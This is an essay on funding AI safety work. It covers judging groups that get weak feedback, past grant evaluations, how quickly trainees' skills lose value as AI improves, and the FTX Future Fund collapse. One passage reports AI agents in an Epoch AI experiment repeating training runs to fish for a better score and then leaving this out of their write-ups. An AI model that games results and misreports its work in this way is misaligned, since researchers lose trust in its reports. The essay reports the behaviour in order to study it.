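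Some of the charities had good answers. The career-advice charity 80,000 Hours said it spent around 5–10% of staff time evaluating its impact. It used the number of calls only as an early indicator, which it had checked against later career changes. Supporters of Founders Pledge, which encourages entrepreneurs to donate, said it multiplied the money it moved by estimates of how effective the receiving charities were. The critic pointed out that estimating what a charity will achieve is different from checking what past donations did. That distinction also applies to AI safety grants, since the case for a grant is nearly always a forecast.

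Leverage Research is a more extreme case. People from effective altruism and rationality meetups in Boston started it in 2011, and it was best known for psychological research into how people think and how they could become more capable. In 2012 it presented evidence for its main idea, Connection Theory, and outside readers found the evidence weak. Leverage later took the paper off its website and published little of its research. A member of its communications staff later said that writing for outsiders took time away from research and became harder as the group built up its own concepts. The original project broke up in 2019.

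Some former members of Leverage believe that they made groundbreaking discoveries. An outside critic who read the Connection Theory paper and four later reports found no sign of such discoveries. The critic thought the researchers were capable but had cut themselves off from anyone who could correct them, and so could not tell whether their ideas were new or useful. Leverage disagrees with that conclusion.

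Leverage could have run psychology experiments and asked other psychologists to check them, so its feedback was weak largely by its own choice. Its excuse was that outsiders lacked the background to judge its work, and this became truer every year because the group had stopped explaining itself. An AI safety group that works in private for several years could end up in the same position, even if it had good reasons for secrecy at first.

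The critic and Leverage's founder eventually agreed on a bet. The founder wins if, by October 2032, a Leverage paper based mainly on research from before 2019 has at least 100 citations from people who never worked there. The stake is only a $100 donation, but both sides have agreed to a test that could prove them wrong.

### Signs of an honest difficulty

A funder can look for behaviour that is easy for an honest group but uncomfortable for one using weak feedback as an excuse. Five signs seem useful, though each has misled someone or could easily do so: predictions made in advance, stated conditions for stopping, use of the work by outsiders, published failures, and outside review.

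Predictions help only if they could turn out wrong. In August 2026, the forecasting company FutureSearch used its AI forecaster on 18 AI safety funding proposals, as an employee describes in *Using forecasts to inform donation decisions*. For each proposal, it estimated the chance that a named outsider would take some costly, publicly documented action based on the work by the end of 2028. It put the chance that two AI safety groups would adopt Abram Demski's research at 22% without a donation and 33% with the full $144,000 requested. It put the chance that two official government proceedings would cite journalism supported by the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism at 78% without a donation and 81% with full funding. If those citations appear, a donor to Tarbell will learn very little about whether the donation mattered.

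A condition for stopping should be specific enough that everyone can see when it has been met. Redwood's first project aimed to train a system that never, as far as anyone could tell, produced text in which someone got hurt. Because the target was clear, its researchers could see that they had missed it. A group could avoid stopping by choosing a condition that will never occur, or by giving the same project a new name.

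Use by outsiders is weaker evidence of usefulness than it seems. Many researchers used sparse autoencoders while the method was failing to help with practical tasks. Allied groups can also cite each other's work.

Published failures are fairly hard to fake, although a group can admit small ones and keep quiet about the one that matters. Publishing them can also draw criticism. Redwood wrote openly in 2022 that it had fallen well short of its target, and *Critiques of Prominent AI Safety Labs* used that statement as evidence against Redwood, calling the failure wholly unsurprising. The criticism may have been fair, since many researchers had already failed at similar problems, but other groups may have concluded from it that saying nothing is safer.

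Outside review depends on who chooses the reviewers and what they get to read. Outsiders could neither use nor review most of MIRI's secret 2017 programme. A funder who looked only at outside use and outside review would have suspected MIRI of hiding something, yet its leaders announced the programme's failure themselves.

Two hypothetical groups each spend $3 million a year, and after three years neither can show that it has made AI safer. One works on a mathematical theory of when an AI system could trust a successor it builds. The other designs tests to catch AI models that deceive their users.

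| Sign | Theory group | Testing group | How to game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction in advance | Gave itself a 30% chance of proving a named theorem within two years | Predicts "important progress" every year | Predict something nearly certain |
| Condition for stopping | Will drop the approach if a known counterexample still stands next June | Has none, because its tests are "for future models" | Choose a condition that can't occur |
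| Use by outsiders | One university team has extended a minor result | Many citations, mostly from former staff | Exchange citations with allies |
| Published failures | Published two failed proofs and explained the errors | None | Admit only small failures |
| Outside review | Two mathematicians with no ties to the group read its drafts | Its own advisers praise it | Choose friendly reviewers or hide the weak parts |

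The theory group gets much weaker feedback than the testing group, but a funder has more reason to trust it because of how it behaves. The testing group could try its tests today on models that researchers have deliberately trained to deceive, so it is making an excuse when it says its tests can only be judged on future models. The theory group might reasonably say the same about its own work.

The signs suggest whether a group would notice and admit that it was wrong. That affects the redirectable share, because a project is unlikely to change direction while its leaders insist that it is working. The signs don't show whether proving the theorem would make AI safer, and the testing group could even turn out to have the more useful idea.

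Rewarding a sign makes it less informative. Suppose 60% of sound groups and 20% of failing ones publish a serious prediction. If a funder starts with even odds, a prediction raises the chance that a group is sound to 75%. Once grants depend on predictions, failing groups will learn to publish ones that are unlikely to be wrong. If half of all failing groups publish a prediction, seeing one raises the chance to only about 55%. A funder can slow this by checking how difficult the predictions were and by asking about several signs.

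### What outside evaluations have found

Few people have tried to evaluate AI safety organizations from outside. In *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?*, Trazzi (2025) asked for public estimates of how much good AI safety charities do per dollar. The best-known comparison, an annual review by Larks, had no concrete measures of impact and ended in 2021. Evaluators also get weak feedback. Larks has said that it was never clear how many people the review helped, and that it became a huge and somewhat painful amount of work.

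The most systematic check of past grants is *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (Sempere, 2021). The Long-Term Future Fund made grants, often to individuals, for AI safety and related causes. Sempere searched for public information on 23 of them, worth $803,650 in total, at least two years after they were made. Eleven had gone as well as expected or better, and six had gone worse. There was too little information to judge the other six, which had received 36% of the money. The success rate was therefore between 48% and 74%, depending on what those six achieved. When Sempere followed up on some of the obscure grants, a few turned out to have produced work that was unpublished or hard to find.

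Sempere kept most of the individual verdicts private to avoid hurting people who had taken sensible risks. One of the two published examples is a $39,000 grant to Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI alignment. The average audience per video rose from about 20,000 to 107,000, and Sempere rated the grant more successful than expected. But the purpose was to produce researchers, donors or some wider change in society, and Sempere could not tell whether the videos had done that.

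*Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp*, by Sam Holton and Misha Yagudin of the consultancy Arb Research, had a similar limitation. The camp puts newcomers into small research teams for a few weeks. Of 101 participants in three online camps, 21 later published their first work on AI, not counting their camp projects. Eight of those seemed to have changed career because of the camp. The central estimate of the cost was $12,000–30,000 per additional researcher, which is cheap. However, Holton and Yagudin couldn't measure the quality of the research, so a camp that sent people into a worthless agenda could have scored just as well. The camp's organizers had commissioned the study, and Arb's directors had attended the camp, which the report disclosed.

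Anonymous Omega was much harsher about Redwood, finding its research underwhelming for the money and noting that several people had lost their jobs in each of two changes of direction. It also credited Redwood for changing direction at all, since many organizations persist with a poor agenda. Redwood's researchers later developed AI control, which OpenAI and Anthropic now offer as a topic for trainees. The review may therefore have been right about the early work and still a poor guide to Redwood's later work.

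The reviewers stayed anonymous because they thought signing would damage their careers. *Against Anonymous Hit Pieces* objected that people should be able to face their accusers and that anyone could abuse such anonymous criticism. Both concerns are reasonable in a field where a critic's next employer or grantmaker may be a friend of the people under review.

Evaluators of funds have mostly had to judge how grantmakers work. Townsend (2023), in *Evaluation report — Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund*, found solid procedures for choosing grants, but no good reason to prefer either that fund or the Long-Term Future Fund over the other. Experts often disagreed about whether a particular grant had done good or harm. Townsend worked for Giving What We Can, a charity that promotes effective giving and had initiated the Longview fund. The charity could spare only about ten researcher-days for each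 evaluation.

Both of those funds are now closing. According to Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund*, the charity approached eight possible evaluators of work on global catastrophic risks in 2026, and only one, a fund for nuclear weapons policy, was available and ready for assessment. The charity plans another round in early 2027, shortly before most Anthropic employees can sell or give away their shares. A small delay would leave many new donors without an independent opinion on who should advise them.

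### The danger of demanding results

Many researchers reply that pressure for measurable results would push the field towards easy problems, and they are right to worry. Suppose ten groups work on hard problems, each with a 5% chance per year of a result that outsiders can verify, and ten work on easier problems, each with a 60% chance. If a funder drops every group that has no such result within two years, about one of the hard-problem groups will keep its funding, along with about eight of the others. If Wentworth is right that the greatest dangers are where trial and error fails, the funder will have dropped most of the groups that mattered.

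The reply is much weaker when the demand is for predictions, stopping conditions and honest accounts of failure. The theory group in the example met all three demands without proving its theorem. A funder who treats a well-explained dead end as a good use of a grant also reduces a group's temptation to switch to something easy.

*Critiques of Prominent AI Safety Labs* estimates that writing things down takes perhaps 10–20% of a research project. For a group that spends $3 million a year on research, that would be $300,000–600,000 a year. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes researchers who are reluctant to write papers because they expect human-level AI soon. If they have only two years, a polished paper may well be a poor use of three months. But a five-page memo for the funder would take a few days, and the group would probably need something similar to train its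 next recruit.

The need for secrecy is a stronger reason not to publish, because some safety research could also help people build more capable AI. But a group can still have its work reviewed by someone who agrees to keep it confidential. Open Philanthropy had this kind of access to Redwood, and the close ties that came with it led Anonymous Omega to question Open Philanthropy's impartiality. A good confidential reviewer needs enough expertise to follow the work and enough independence to criticize it. Few people in such a small field have both, so a funder who expects to need such reviewers in 2027 will have to start looking before the money arrives.

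## Skills that lose their value before the money comes

Finding a good reviewer before the money arrives helps only if the reviewer's knowledge is still useful in 2027. The same is true of the people AI safety groups are training now. Their skills can lose value if a research method falls out of use or AI systems learn to do the work.

### General, specific and exposed skills

In the 1960s the economist Gary Becker distinguished general training, which makes a worker more productive at many employers, from specific training, which helps only at the employer that provides it. Employers have little reason to pay for general training, because the worker can take the skill elsewhere or ask for a wage that reflects it. A philanthropic funder doesn't mind if trainees change employers as long as they stay in AI safety, but it cares more about whether their skills carry over to other research agendas.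 General skills raise the redirectable share because researchers can use them on different problems. The ability to design a fair comparison is useful almost anywhere, for example, whereas knowing how to tune a sparse autoencoder is of little use outside that technique.

General skills don't protect people from automation. Programming is among the most general skills a technical researcher has, and it is one of the things AI does best. Knowing which ministry official actually drafts the rules on AI is very specific, but a better model does little to reduce its value. Teaching only general skills protects a funder against choosing the wrong agenda, but the funder may still be training people for work that AI will soon do.

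### What a 30% loss does

A skill that loses 30% of its value each year, a rate chosen only for illustration, keeps 70% of its original value after one year, 49% after two and 34% after three. Whether building early is better than waiting is sensitive to this loss. In the earlier model, early capacity lost 20% of its value before the money came. With half of misdirected capacity redirectable, building early was worth 24.4 and waiting 24. Building early is worth 18.0 if the loss is 30%, as it would be after one year, and 4.6 if the loss is 51%, as it would be after two. Waiting becomes better once the loss passes about 21%.

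The length of the wait therefore matters a great deal. Most Anthropic employees will be able to sell or give away their shares from spring 2027, roughly five months from now. A skill that loses 30% of its value a year loses about 14% in five months, and building early is then worth 28.4. But if donors leave their money in donor-advised accounts until the end of 2028, the skill will have lost half its value.

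A single rate also hides differences between skills. Suppose skill at running experiments makes up 40% of a trainee's value and loses 60% of its worth each year, while judgement makes up the other 60% and loses 10%. After one year the trainee retains 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.70 of the original value, the same as with a uniform loss of 30%. After two years the trainee retains 0.55 instead of 0.49, and after three, 0.46 instead of 0.34. The loss slows because the skills that age fastest have mostly gone by then and the rest last longer.

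### How quickly technical skills age in ordinary jobs

Deming and Noray (2020) provide the best-known evidence from the wider labour market in *Earnings Dynamics, Changing Job Skills, and STEM Careers*. They used nearly all online job advertisements to measure how the skills required in each occupation changed between 2007 and 2019. In their model, the return to experience depends on how quickly workers learn on the job compared with how quickly their existing skills go out of date. Where skills change quickly, workers gain less from experience, so their pay rises less with age.

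Graduates in computer science, engineering and business start with a large earnings advantage that shrinks quickly. As they gain experience, they also tend to move into occupations that change more slowly. *STEM Careers and the Changing Skill Requirements of Work*, an earlier version of the work, estimated that the return to applied science and engineering degrees falls by more than 50% in the first ten years of work.

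A loss of half in ten years is about 7% a year, far below the 30% in the example, but the two figures measure different things. The 7% is the yearly decline in a pay advantage over other graduates, and both groups kept learning at work, so the skills from the degree itself may have lost value faster. The job advertisements also end in 2019, before language models could write useful code, so AI safety researchers should expect their skills to lose value faster than 7% a year.

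For a funder, how quickly skills go out of date is less useful to know than whether researchers gain new ones as quickly. If 30% of a researcher's skill goes out of date in a year but a year of work adds back 20 percentage points, the researcher ends the year at 90%. Someone who finishes a course and then waits that year for a funded job falls to 70%. Early training therefore loses much less of its value if graduates already have useful work to do.

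### What AI safety programmes teach, and for how long

Most AI safety training pipelines are short. The following details are from cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026), a guide for people trying to enter the field.

| Programme | Length | What participants do | Next opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARENA | 4–5 weeks | Learn alignment engineering | Not yet announced |
| ERA Fellowship | 10 weeks | Research AI safety or governance | January 18 to March 26, 2027 |
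| MATS | 12 weeks, with an optional 6–12 months more | Research with a mentor | Starts January 19, 2027 |
| LASR Labs | 13 weeks | Take a project from idea to publication in a small team | June to September 2027 |
| Astra Fellowship | 5 months | Move into full-time safety work or found an organization | Not yet announced |
| MATS Residency | 6–24 months | Pursue their own long-term research agenda | Applications open in March 2027 |

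Applications for the January programmes have already closed. MATS closed its winter applications on September 6, so even a twelve-week programme takes about seven months from the deadline to the last day. MATS has shortened the wait between cohorts by moving to three a year, and its autumn 2026 programme ran for only ten weeks.

ARENA teaches engineers the technical basics. In most other programmes, participants carry out a project under a more experienced researcher, who usually also passes on a research agenda. Governance programmes work similarly. *UK Winter Fellowship 2026 Wrap-Up* (2026), from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), describes fellows who spent January to April on a supervised research project. GovAI is also recruiting communications, operations and programme management staff for an applied track next summer, but such training is less common.

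MATS's selection process gives some idea of which technical skills it values. About 2,200 people applied for roughly 120 places in summer 2026. According to an unsigned analysis of MATS selection, the score for applicants to the empirical track was weighted 50% on research skills, 35% on technical execution and 15% on soft skills. Machine learning and software engineering, the skills most exposed to automation, fell under technical execution and made up 28% of the whole score. However, the formula only decided who advanced to the final stage, and a programme may select for engineering ability because it plans to spend its time teaching something else.

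### Where the graduates go

MATS says that 446 fellows have passed through its programme in four years, that about 80% of its alumni are still in the field, and that about 10% have co-founded AI safety start-ups. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, an analysis of more than 600 current and former participants from nine fellowships, found a similar share still in the field. The analyst judged each case by eye, without a formal definition of AI safety work, and presented the figure as a rough indication. More than 10% of those participants had gone on to another fellowship, which may mean that one wasn't enough to get them a job.

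Trainees don't always find jobs immediately. Of the people who took part in a MATS extension in 2024, 61% were working full-time on AI safety within five months, and another 22% were doing some related work. A trainee who finishes in April 2027 and takes five months to find a job would start in September.

These figures show whether people stay in the field, but are little help in judging whether they still use what the programme taught. A 2025 survey of MATS alumni gives a better indication. When asked what MATS had done for them, 32 people named research or technical skills, 30 a stronger résumé, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from a mentor. Because the survey was voluntary, successful alumni were probably more likely to respond.

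If those answers are typical, much of the benefit of training doesn't depend on any particular technique. A mentor who knows that a former fellow is careful and honest can still recommend them after AI has taken over the coding. Connections can also help a researcher change topic. But a stronger résumé may simply help one applicant beat another for the same job, which would benefit the trainee a lot but add little to the field.

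### What AI agents can do in research

METR is a nonprofit that tests the abilities of AI systems. Its *June 2026 Progress Report* (2026) found that agents could complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks when people or programs could easily check progress. Agents were much weaker at strategic judgement.

METR also measures how long a task leading models can complete, in human working time. On its original chart, that length doubled every four months, which is an eightfold increase in a year. If leading models could do a week of easily checked engineering today and the trend continued, they could do eight weeks of it next December, nearly the length of an entire fellowship. But research also involves deciding what to build and whether the result means anything.

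Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested those abilities. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers, gave each to an AI agent and asked researchers who wrote the papers to grade the results. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, which some AI safety groups also study, and the other was about detecting when new data differ from the data a model learned from. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on running the model, and separate computing power for experiments.

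The agents did all the engineering. They repaired broken computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. Both papers were still clear rejections, scoring 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents started with sensible hypotheses, similar to the original researchers', but dropped them after small, badly designed tests. One planned 42 hours of open exploration and settled on a method after five. Both agents finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

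AI reviewers found many of the flaws the human experts found, but they listed serious flaws alongside trivial ones. The agents responded mainly by adding caveats. A good researcher would have recognized which criticism meant starting again.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a more measurable test by Epoch AI. AI agents had to invent a training method as good as one in a recent human paper they had not seen. Epoch AI gave each agent 3,000 hours of computing on specialized chips. After an adjustment for slower training, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, apparently by reusing older methods. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 produced no useful improvement.

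Both agents, Fable 5 and Sol, inflated their scores by repeating nearly identical training runs until one scored higher by chance. In the transcripts, Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up barely mentioned them, and Sol's left them out. The researchers had to check everything, which used up much of the time the agents were meant to save. Newer models that had probably seen the human paper in training did better but still didn't match it, so carrying out a known idea was also difficult.

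These experiments are small. Kirgis and colleagues tested two questions, and Owen and Bye report on one invention. The graders in the Kirgis study also knew that AI had written the papers, and had already answered the questions in their own way. The models in these experiments are no longer the latest, but Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models, including the two strongest on Epoch AI's index, met Epoch AI's standard for employees on tasks from its own work.

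METR's newest tests found a similar gap in work close to AI safety (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, November 2026). Models designed new evaluations of AI systems, but METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Some alignment research consists of these two activities.

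### The forecast for 2027

The AI Futures Project is the forecasting group behind the *AI 2027* scenario. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all predict that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. They mean AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

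Their methods give dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. The biggest influence on the forecast was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI's contribution made progress about 1.7 times as fast. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of such a speed-up by November.

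Either AI research has accelerated in a way that almost nobody expected, or the estimate is too high. Outsiders can't easily tell which, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was able to share its main conclusions. Researchers at both organizations were very uncertain about how to interpret the evidence.

The group's forecasts have also moved a lot this year. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in their original scenario. Two months later, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. As recently as August, Kokotajlo gave only even odds that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029. A funder planning a two-year programme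 shouldn't treat the latest date as settled, though it is sensible to change a forecast in response to evidence.

The condition about a deliberate slowdown also matters, because a long pause across the industry would give trainees more time to use what they have learned. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) relays an Ars Technica report that Anthropic has delayed training its next model and introduced a 14-day waiting period on AI self-improvement. That wait changes little by itself. OpenAI has also called for a slower pace but has not committed to specific measures.

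The experiments on research agents make February 2027 look too early. The method that gives this date usually assumes that, by September 2026, AI had a typical researcher's judgement about which experiments to run. The agents in both experiments fell well short of that. The dates in late 2027 and 2028 are harder to dismiss, since AI companies may have better models than outsiders can test, and a weakness in judgement could disappear as quickly as earlier weaknesses in coding did.

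### Training times against these dates

ERA's winter fellows finish in late March, and MATS's winter fellows will finish around mid-April if they stay for twelve weeks. Both groups will be ready to work at about the time Anthropic employees can first give away most of their shares. They will have eight or nine months to work if a superhuman AI researcher arrives at the end of 2027, and more than a year if it arrives in mid-2028.

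People who start next summer have less time. LASR's summer cohort ends in September 2027, and a six-month extension would take a participant into 2028. Someone who starts a two-year stay in the MATS Residency in 2027 will finish in 2029, after every date the AI Futures Project's methods give. But residents do research throughout, so they can be useful before they finish. A long course that mainly taught people to run experiments would be a much worse bet.

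If progress is several years slower than forecast, most of the current training will have time to be useful. A funder who thinks the forecast has a 50% chance of being right still has reason to prefer programmes whose participants do useful work within months, because these programmes lose little if progress is slow.

### Which skills are most exposed

The evidence allows a rough ranking of the skills that AI safety groups need.

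| Skill | Exposure over the next two years | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Running experiments | High | Agents completed all the engineering for two research projects |
| Choosing problems | Moderate, and uncertain | Agents proposed sensible ideas but gave up on good ones too early |
| Judging results | Moderate, and uncertain | AI reviewers found real flaws but could not tell which mattered most |
| Managing people | Probably low | Inference from the need for trust and authority |
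| Assessing grants | Mixed | Inference: AI can sort applications, but judging founders is harder |
| Policy work | Mixed | Inference: drafting is exposed, relationships with officials less so |

The evidence is strongest for the first row. The next two rows are based on a few small tests of models that are improving quickly. The last three are inferences from what the jobs involve, since the experiments above tested research and engineering.

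Grant assessment shows why a job title is a poor guide to which skills AI will replace, since some parts of the job are easier to automate than others. MATS already uses language models to remove clearly unsuitable applicants and score the rest, while mentors make the final rankings. A grantmaker could similarly have a model do the first reading of proposals, but would still have to judge whether a founder can run an organization, and often wouldn't learn for years whether that judgment was right. Such weak feedback makes it hard to train an AI for that part of the job and to know whether the training worked. It makes training and evaluating human grantmakers hard too, so they may not do that part well even if it is slow to be automated.

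In policy work, an AI can summarize a bill or draft a response to a consultation, but a minister's adviser may still prefer to call someone who has given good advice before. That trust takes time to build, which favours an early start, but it can disappear if the adviser loses their job after an election.

Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* offers a better way to make such a ranking. It divides the work of AI company researchers into more than sixty tasks and rates each one from 0 to 5 on how far current AI automates it. A training programme could do the same for safety work, repeat the ratings every few months and drop lessons on tasks that no longer need people.

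Even experts can get these rankings wrong. Before their experiment, Kirgis and colleagues asked twelve of their collaborators to predict the results. Nine of the eleven who answered a question about engineering expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix, but the agents fixed nearly all their errors. The collaborators did better on judgement, where ten of the twelve correctly predicted that the agents would take shortcuts. A funder should therefore not spend its whole training budget on the skill that looks safest today.

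Another reason to keep teaching some exposed skills is that people usually learn to judge experiments by running them. A researcher who has spent weeks chasing a result that turned out to be a formatting error will look for formatting errors in an agent's work. If programmes stop teaching people to run experiments as soon as agents can do it, they may produce fewer people who can recognize a bad experiment. It is unclear how much hands-on practice this takes, and supervising agents may teach the same lessons faster.

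### Saving the money to buy AI labour

Instead of training people for work that AI may soon do, a donor could save the money and buy AI labour later. If the price of good research falls sharply, a dollar saved now could buy far more of it. MacAskill and Taylor discuss this option on Forethought's podcast and also consider how donors might spend money after superintelligence arrives.

But the discussion also covers problems other than AI takeover, such as how to reach a good future once takeover has been avoided. Saving money suits those problems better than it suits AI safety, because money held until after superintelligence can't help prevent a takeover that happens first. For AI safety, the best time to buy AI labour would be the period, perhaps a brief one, when AI can do most research but people can still affect the outcome.

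How much of that labour is useful depends on how many people can direct and check it. Let L be the amount of AI research that a funder can buy, N the number of people able to supervise it, and k the amount that each person can supervise in a year. The useful output is then

useful research = min(L, kN)

Suppose a funder has $10 million, and AI can do a year of a human researcher's work for $50,000. The funder can buy 200 researcher-years, but if there are only five capable supervisors and each can handle 20 researcher-years, only 100 are useful. If the funder had earlier spent $1 million of that money training five more supervisors, each would have cost $200,000, which is within the $155,000–285,000 that the MATS Residency pays for a year. The remaining $9 million would buy 180 researcher-years, and ten supervisors could handle all of them, so useful output would be 80% higher.

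If AI can check its own work by then, the funder who paid for training gets 180 researcher-years instead of 200. Training gains 80 researcher-years if the work needs human supervisors and loses 20 if it doesn't. On these invented numbers, the funder should train people unless there is more than an 80% chance that human supervision will be unnecessary.

The example assumes that the funder can't hire supervisors later, which is too strong an assumption. Universities and AI companies employ many people who can judge experiments, and some would move for a good salary. But during a funding surge, every other funder would also be trying to hire them. The example also assumes that training succeeds. If only half of the trainees became good supervisors, the $1 million would add two or three supervisors, and the useful output would rise to 140 or 160.

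AI reviewers could reduce the need for human supervisors. In the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, the agents' own reviewing system never recommended accepting a paper, and the human experts agreed. But both papers were bad, so the experiment couldn't show whether the system would have recognized a good one. Supervisors are likely to remain useful for longer in conceptual alignment research than in ordinary engineering, because conceptual work is harder to check.

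MacAskill and Taylor also discuss why wealthy donors should consider delegating much of their giving. Donors who do so will need delegates with good judgement, and training them takes longer than opening a savings account.

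## Capacity built on money that does not come

Trained supervisors can't do much for AI safety if nobody pays their salaries. In November 2022 the largest fortune promised to the field disappeared in about a week, and people who had changed jobs, hired staff or planned degrees around it had to find other money. That loss is the closest precedent for a failure of the AI wealth that groups now expect to arrive.

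### Nine months of the FTX Future Fund

Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, intended to give away nearly all of a fortune then estimated at $24 billion. In late February 2022 his foundation launched the FTX Future Fund, which made grants to improve humanity's long-term prospects. Kahn (2022) reported in *Sam Bankman-Fried pledged billions to charity* that the fund planned to give at least $100 million, and possibly $1 billion, in its first year.

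By June the FTX Future Fund had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million. Its staff themselves chose 25, worth $73 million. Another 69 came from an open call that drew over 1,700 applications in three weeks. For the other 168, the fund gave more than 100 outsiders budgets of $100,000 to a few million dollars each, and usually approved their choices within 72 hours.

AI accounted for 76 of the grants but only $20 million, or about 15%, of the money. The fund probably did more for AI safety than these figures suggest, because it spent another $34 million on effective altruism. Members of this movement try to do as much good as possible with their money and careers, and many AI safety researchers have come from it.

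The larger AI grants included $5 million for the research group Ought to build Elicit, a research assistant based on language models, and $1.5 million for the mathematician Lionel Levine and his students at Cornell to work on alignment theory. AI Impacts received up to $250,000 to repeat a survey of AI experts. A summer course in machine learning safety for up to 100 students received up to $490,000.

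Many of the smaller grants paid for individuals to retrain or change careers. By June the fund had made more than 30 grants of this kind, including $37,500 for Thomas Kwa and $42,600 for Andi Peng to do AI safety research. The fund was proud of how quickly it could make them. When Braden Leach, a law graduate, had to choose between a law firm and biosecurity policy, the fund approved a grant within 24 hours, and he turned the firm down.

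New founders did not appear as quickly. The fund hoped its open call would attract entrepreneurs from outside the field, but most of the applications it liked came from people already working on its causes. More than half of the outsiders with grantmaking budgets had made no grants by June. The fund planned to recruit founders directly and start an organization of its own, so it was building capacity for a much larger budget when it collapsed.

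Will MacAskill, an adviser to the fund, had set out the reasoning that May in *EA and the current funding situation* (MacAskill 2022). He argued that if the movement built the means to spend large sums, it could later decide not to use them, whereas if it built nothing, it would lose time when the money came. He warned that total funding could fall a lot if FTX crashed, but he thought people should prepare mainly for growth, because they could do more good if funding grew.

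This argument applies to things that cost little to leave idle, such as a system for reviewing applications. It applies less well to a lawyer who has turned down a job at a firm, because the firm may not repeat its offer. A group that expands and then loses the money is also worse off than if it had never expanded.

### Money promised, paid and reclaimed

The fund's team resigned on November 10 (Fortune, 2022), and FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues wrote in their resignation statement that they could no longer process grants and that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its commitments.

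Nobody has published the total of those unpaid commitments. The $160 million figure in reports on the collapse is the amount the fund said it had awarded by September 1, including money grantees had already received. The team gave no figure for the unpaid part when it resigned.

The harm from an unpaid grant depended on the recipient's other income. ProPublica, a nonprofit news organization, had received the first part of a $5 million grant from another of Bankman-Fried's foundations when the remaining payments went on hold. Its leaders told staff that they would continue the work with other money. The Deep Dive's *Future Fund Beneficiaries Still Scrambling Months After FTX Collapse* reports that a doctoral student at Cambridge had no other money to fall back on and dropped out.

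Grantees who had already received their money could be made to return it. Prosecutors accused Bankman-Fried of stealing billions of dollars from FTX's customers, and a jury later convicted him of fraud. FTX's new managers wanted to recover what they could for those customers and other creditors. US bankruptcy law lets them reclaim some payments made in the 90 days before a bankruptcy filing. A separate rule on fraudulent transfers covers the two years before the filing, which included the fund's whole existence.

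In February 2023, FTX asked people who had received payments from it to return them by the end of the month. It didn't mention the Future Fund, and two months later none of the fund's grantees had received a formal demand. But FTX had until November 2024 to file claims. A researcher who received a grant in May 2022 therefore waited two and a half years to find out whether they could keep the money.

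The deadline has passed, and FTX does not seem to have extended it. Most American grantees are safe unless FTX had already sued them or they had agreed to give it more time. Grantees elsewhere may have to wait longer, because other countries have their own time limits. One recipient in New Zealand was still waiting for a six-year limit to run out.

Some groups returned money. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, which supports university research groups, did so voluntarily, according to a commenter on *The funding conversation we left unfinished*, a 2025 post comparing the expected Anthropic donations with 2022. Effective Ventures, the charity that housed several effective altruism projects, paid money back in a settlement.

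Longterm Wiki's *EA Institutions' Response to the FTX Collapse* also covers two AI safety groups. The Alignment Research Center returned $1.25 million because it thought the money morally belonged to FTX's customers or creditors. FTX's bankruptcy managers looked into $6.5 million that the company had paid the Center for AI Safety. The wiki's own source check could not confirm either the return or the inquiry. Both groups kept working.

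Most of the other AI safety grants are hard to trace past the collapse. The fund published what it had awarded but not what it had paid out, and its website later disappeared. The case is therefore good evidence about the kinds of harm a failed funder causes, but poor evidence about how many AI safety groups had to dismiss staff.

A few groups had been more careful before the collapse. Our World in Data, which publishes statistics on global problems, turned down a $7.5 million offer after its trustees looked into the donor. Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the online forum LessWrong, accepted a grant even though one of its leaders distrusted Bankman-Fried. He thought taking the money would leave other funders with more to spend elsewhere and make Lightcone more independent. But when Lightcone needed a loan to buy property, he encouraged it to borrow from someone else because he did not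 want a long-term tie to FTX.

Lightcone's approach limited one kind of damage. A group that loses a grant has to cut its plans, but one whose lender goes bankrupt may have to repay a loan on a building it already occupies.

### The rescue and the higher bar

Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) invited applications from Future Fund grantees who worked on AI risk, biosecurity or effective altruism. They could apply if they had lost promised money, or if they had been paid but wanted to set the money aside for FTX's creditors. Open Philanthropy prioritized urgent cases and aimed to answer the others within six weeks. It declined to insure grantees against having to repay FTX. Such insurance might have cost less than replacing every grant, but it could have made grantees more attractive to sue.

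Open Philanthropy intended to replace only some of the lost funding. It judged each application roughly as it would any other, with some allowance for the value of continuity. It expected to raise its standard for all such grants because it was now the main funder for many more projects, and it warned that it might reject a sizeable share of the applicants. A project that the Future Fund had judged good enough in June 2022 could therefore be rejected in 2023 even if its quality had not declined.

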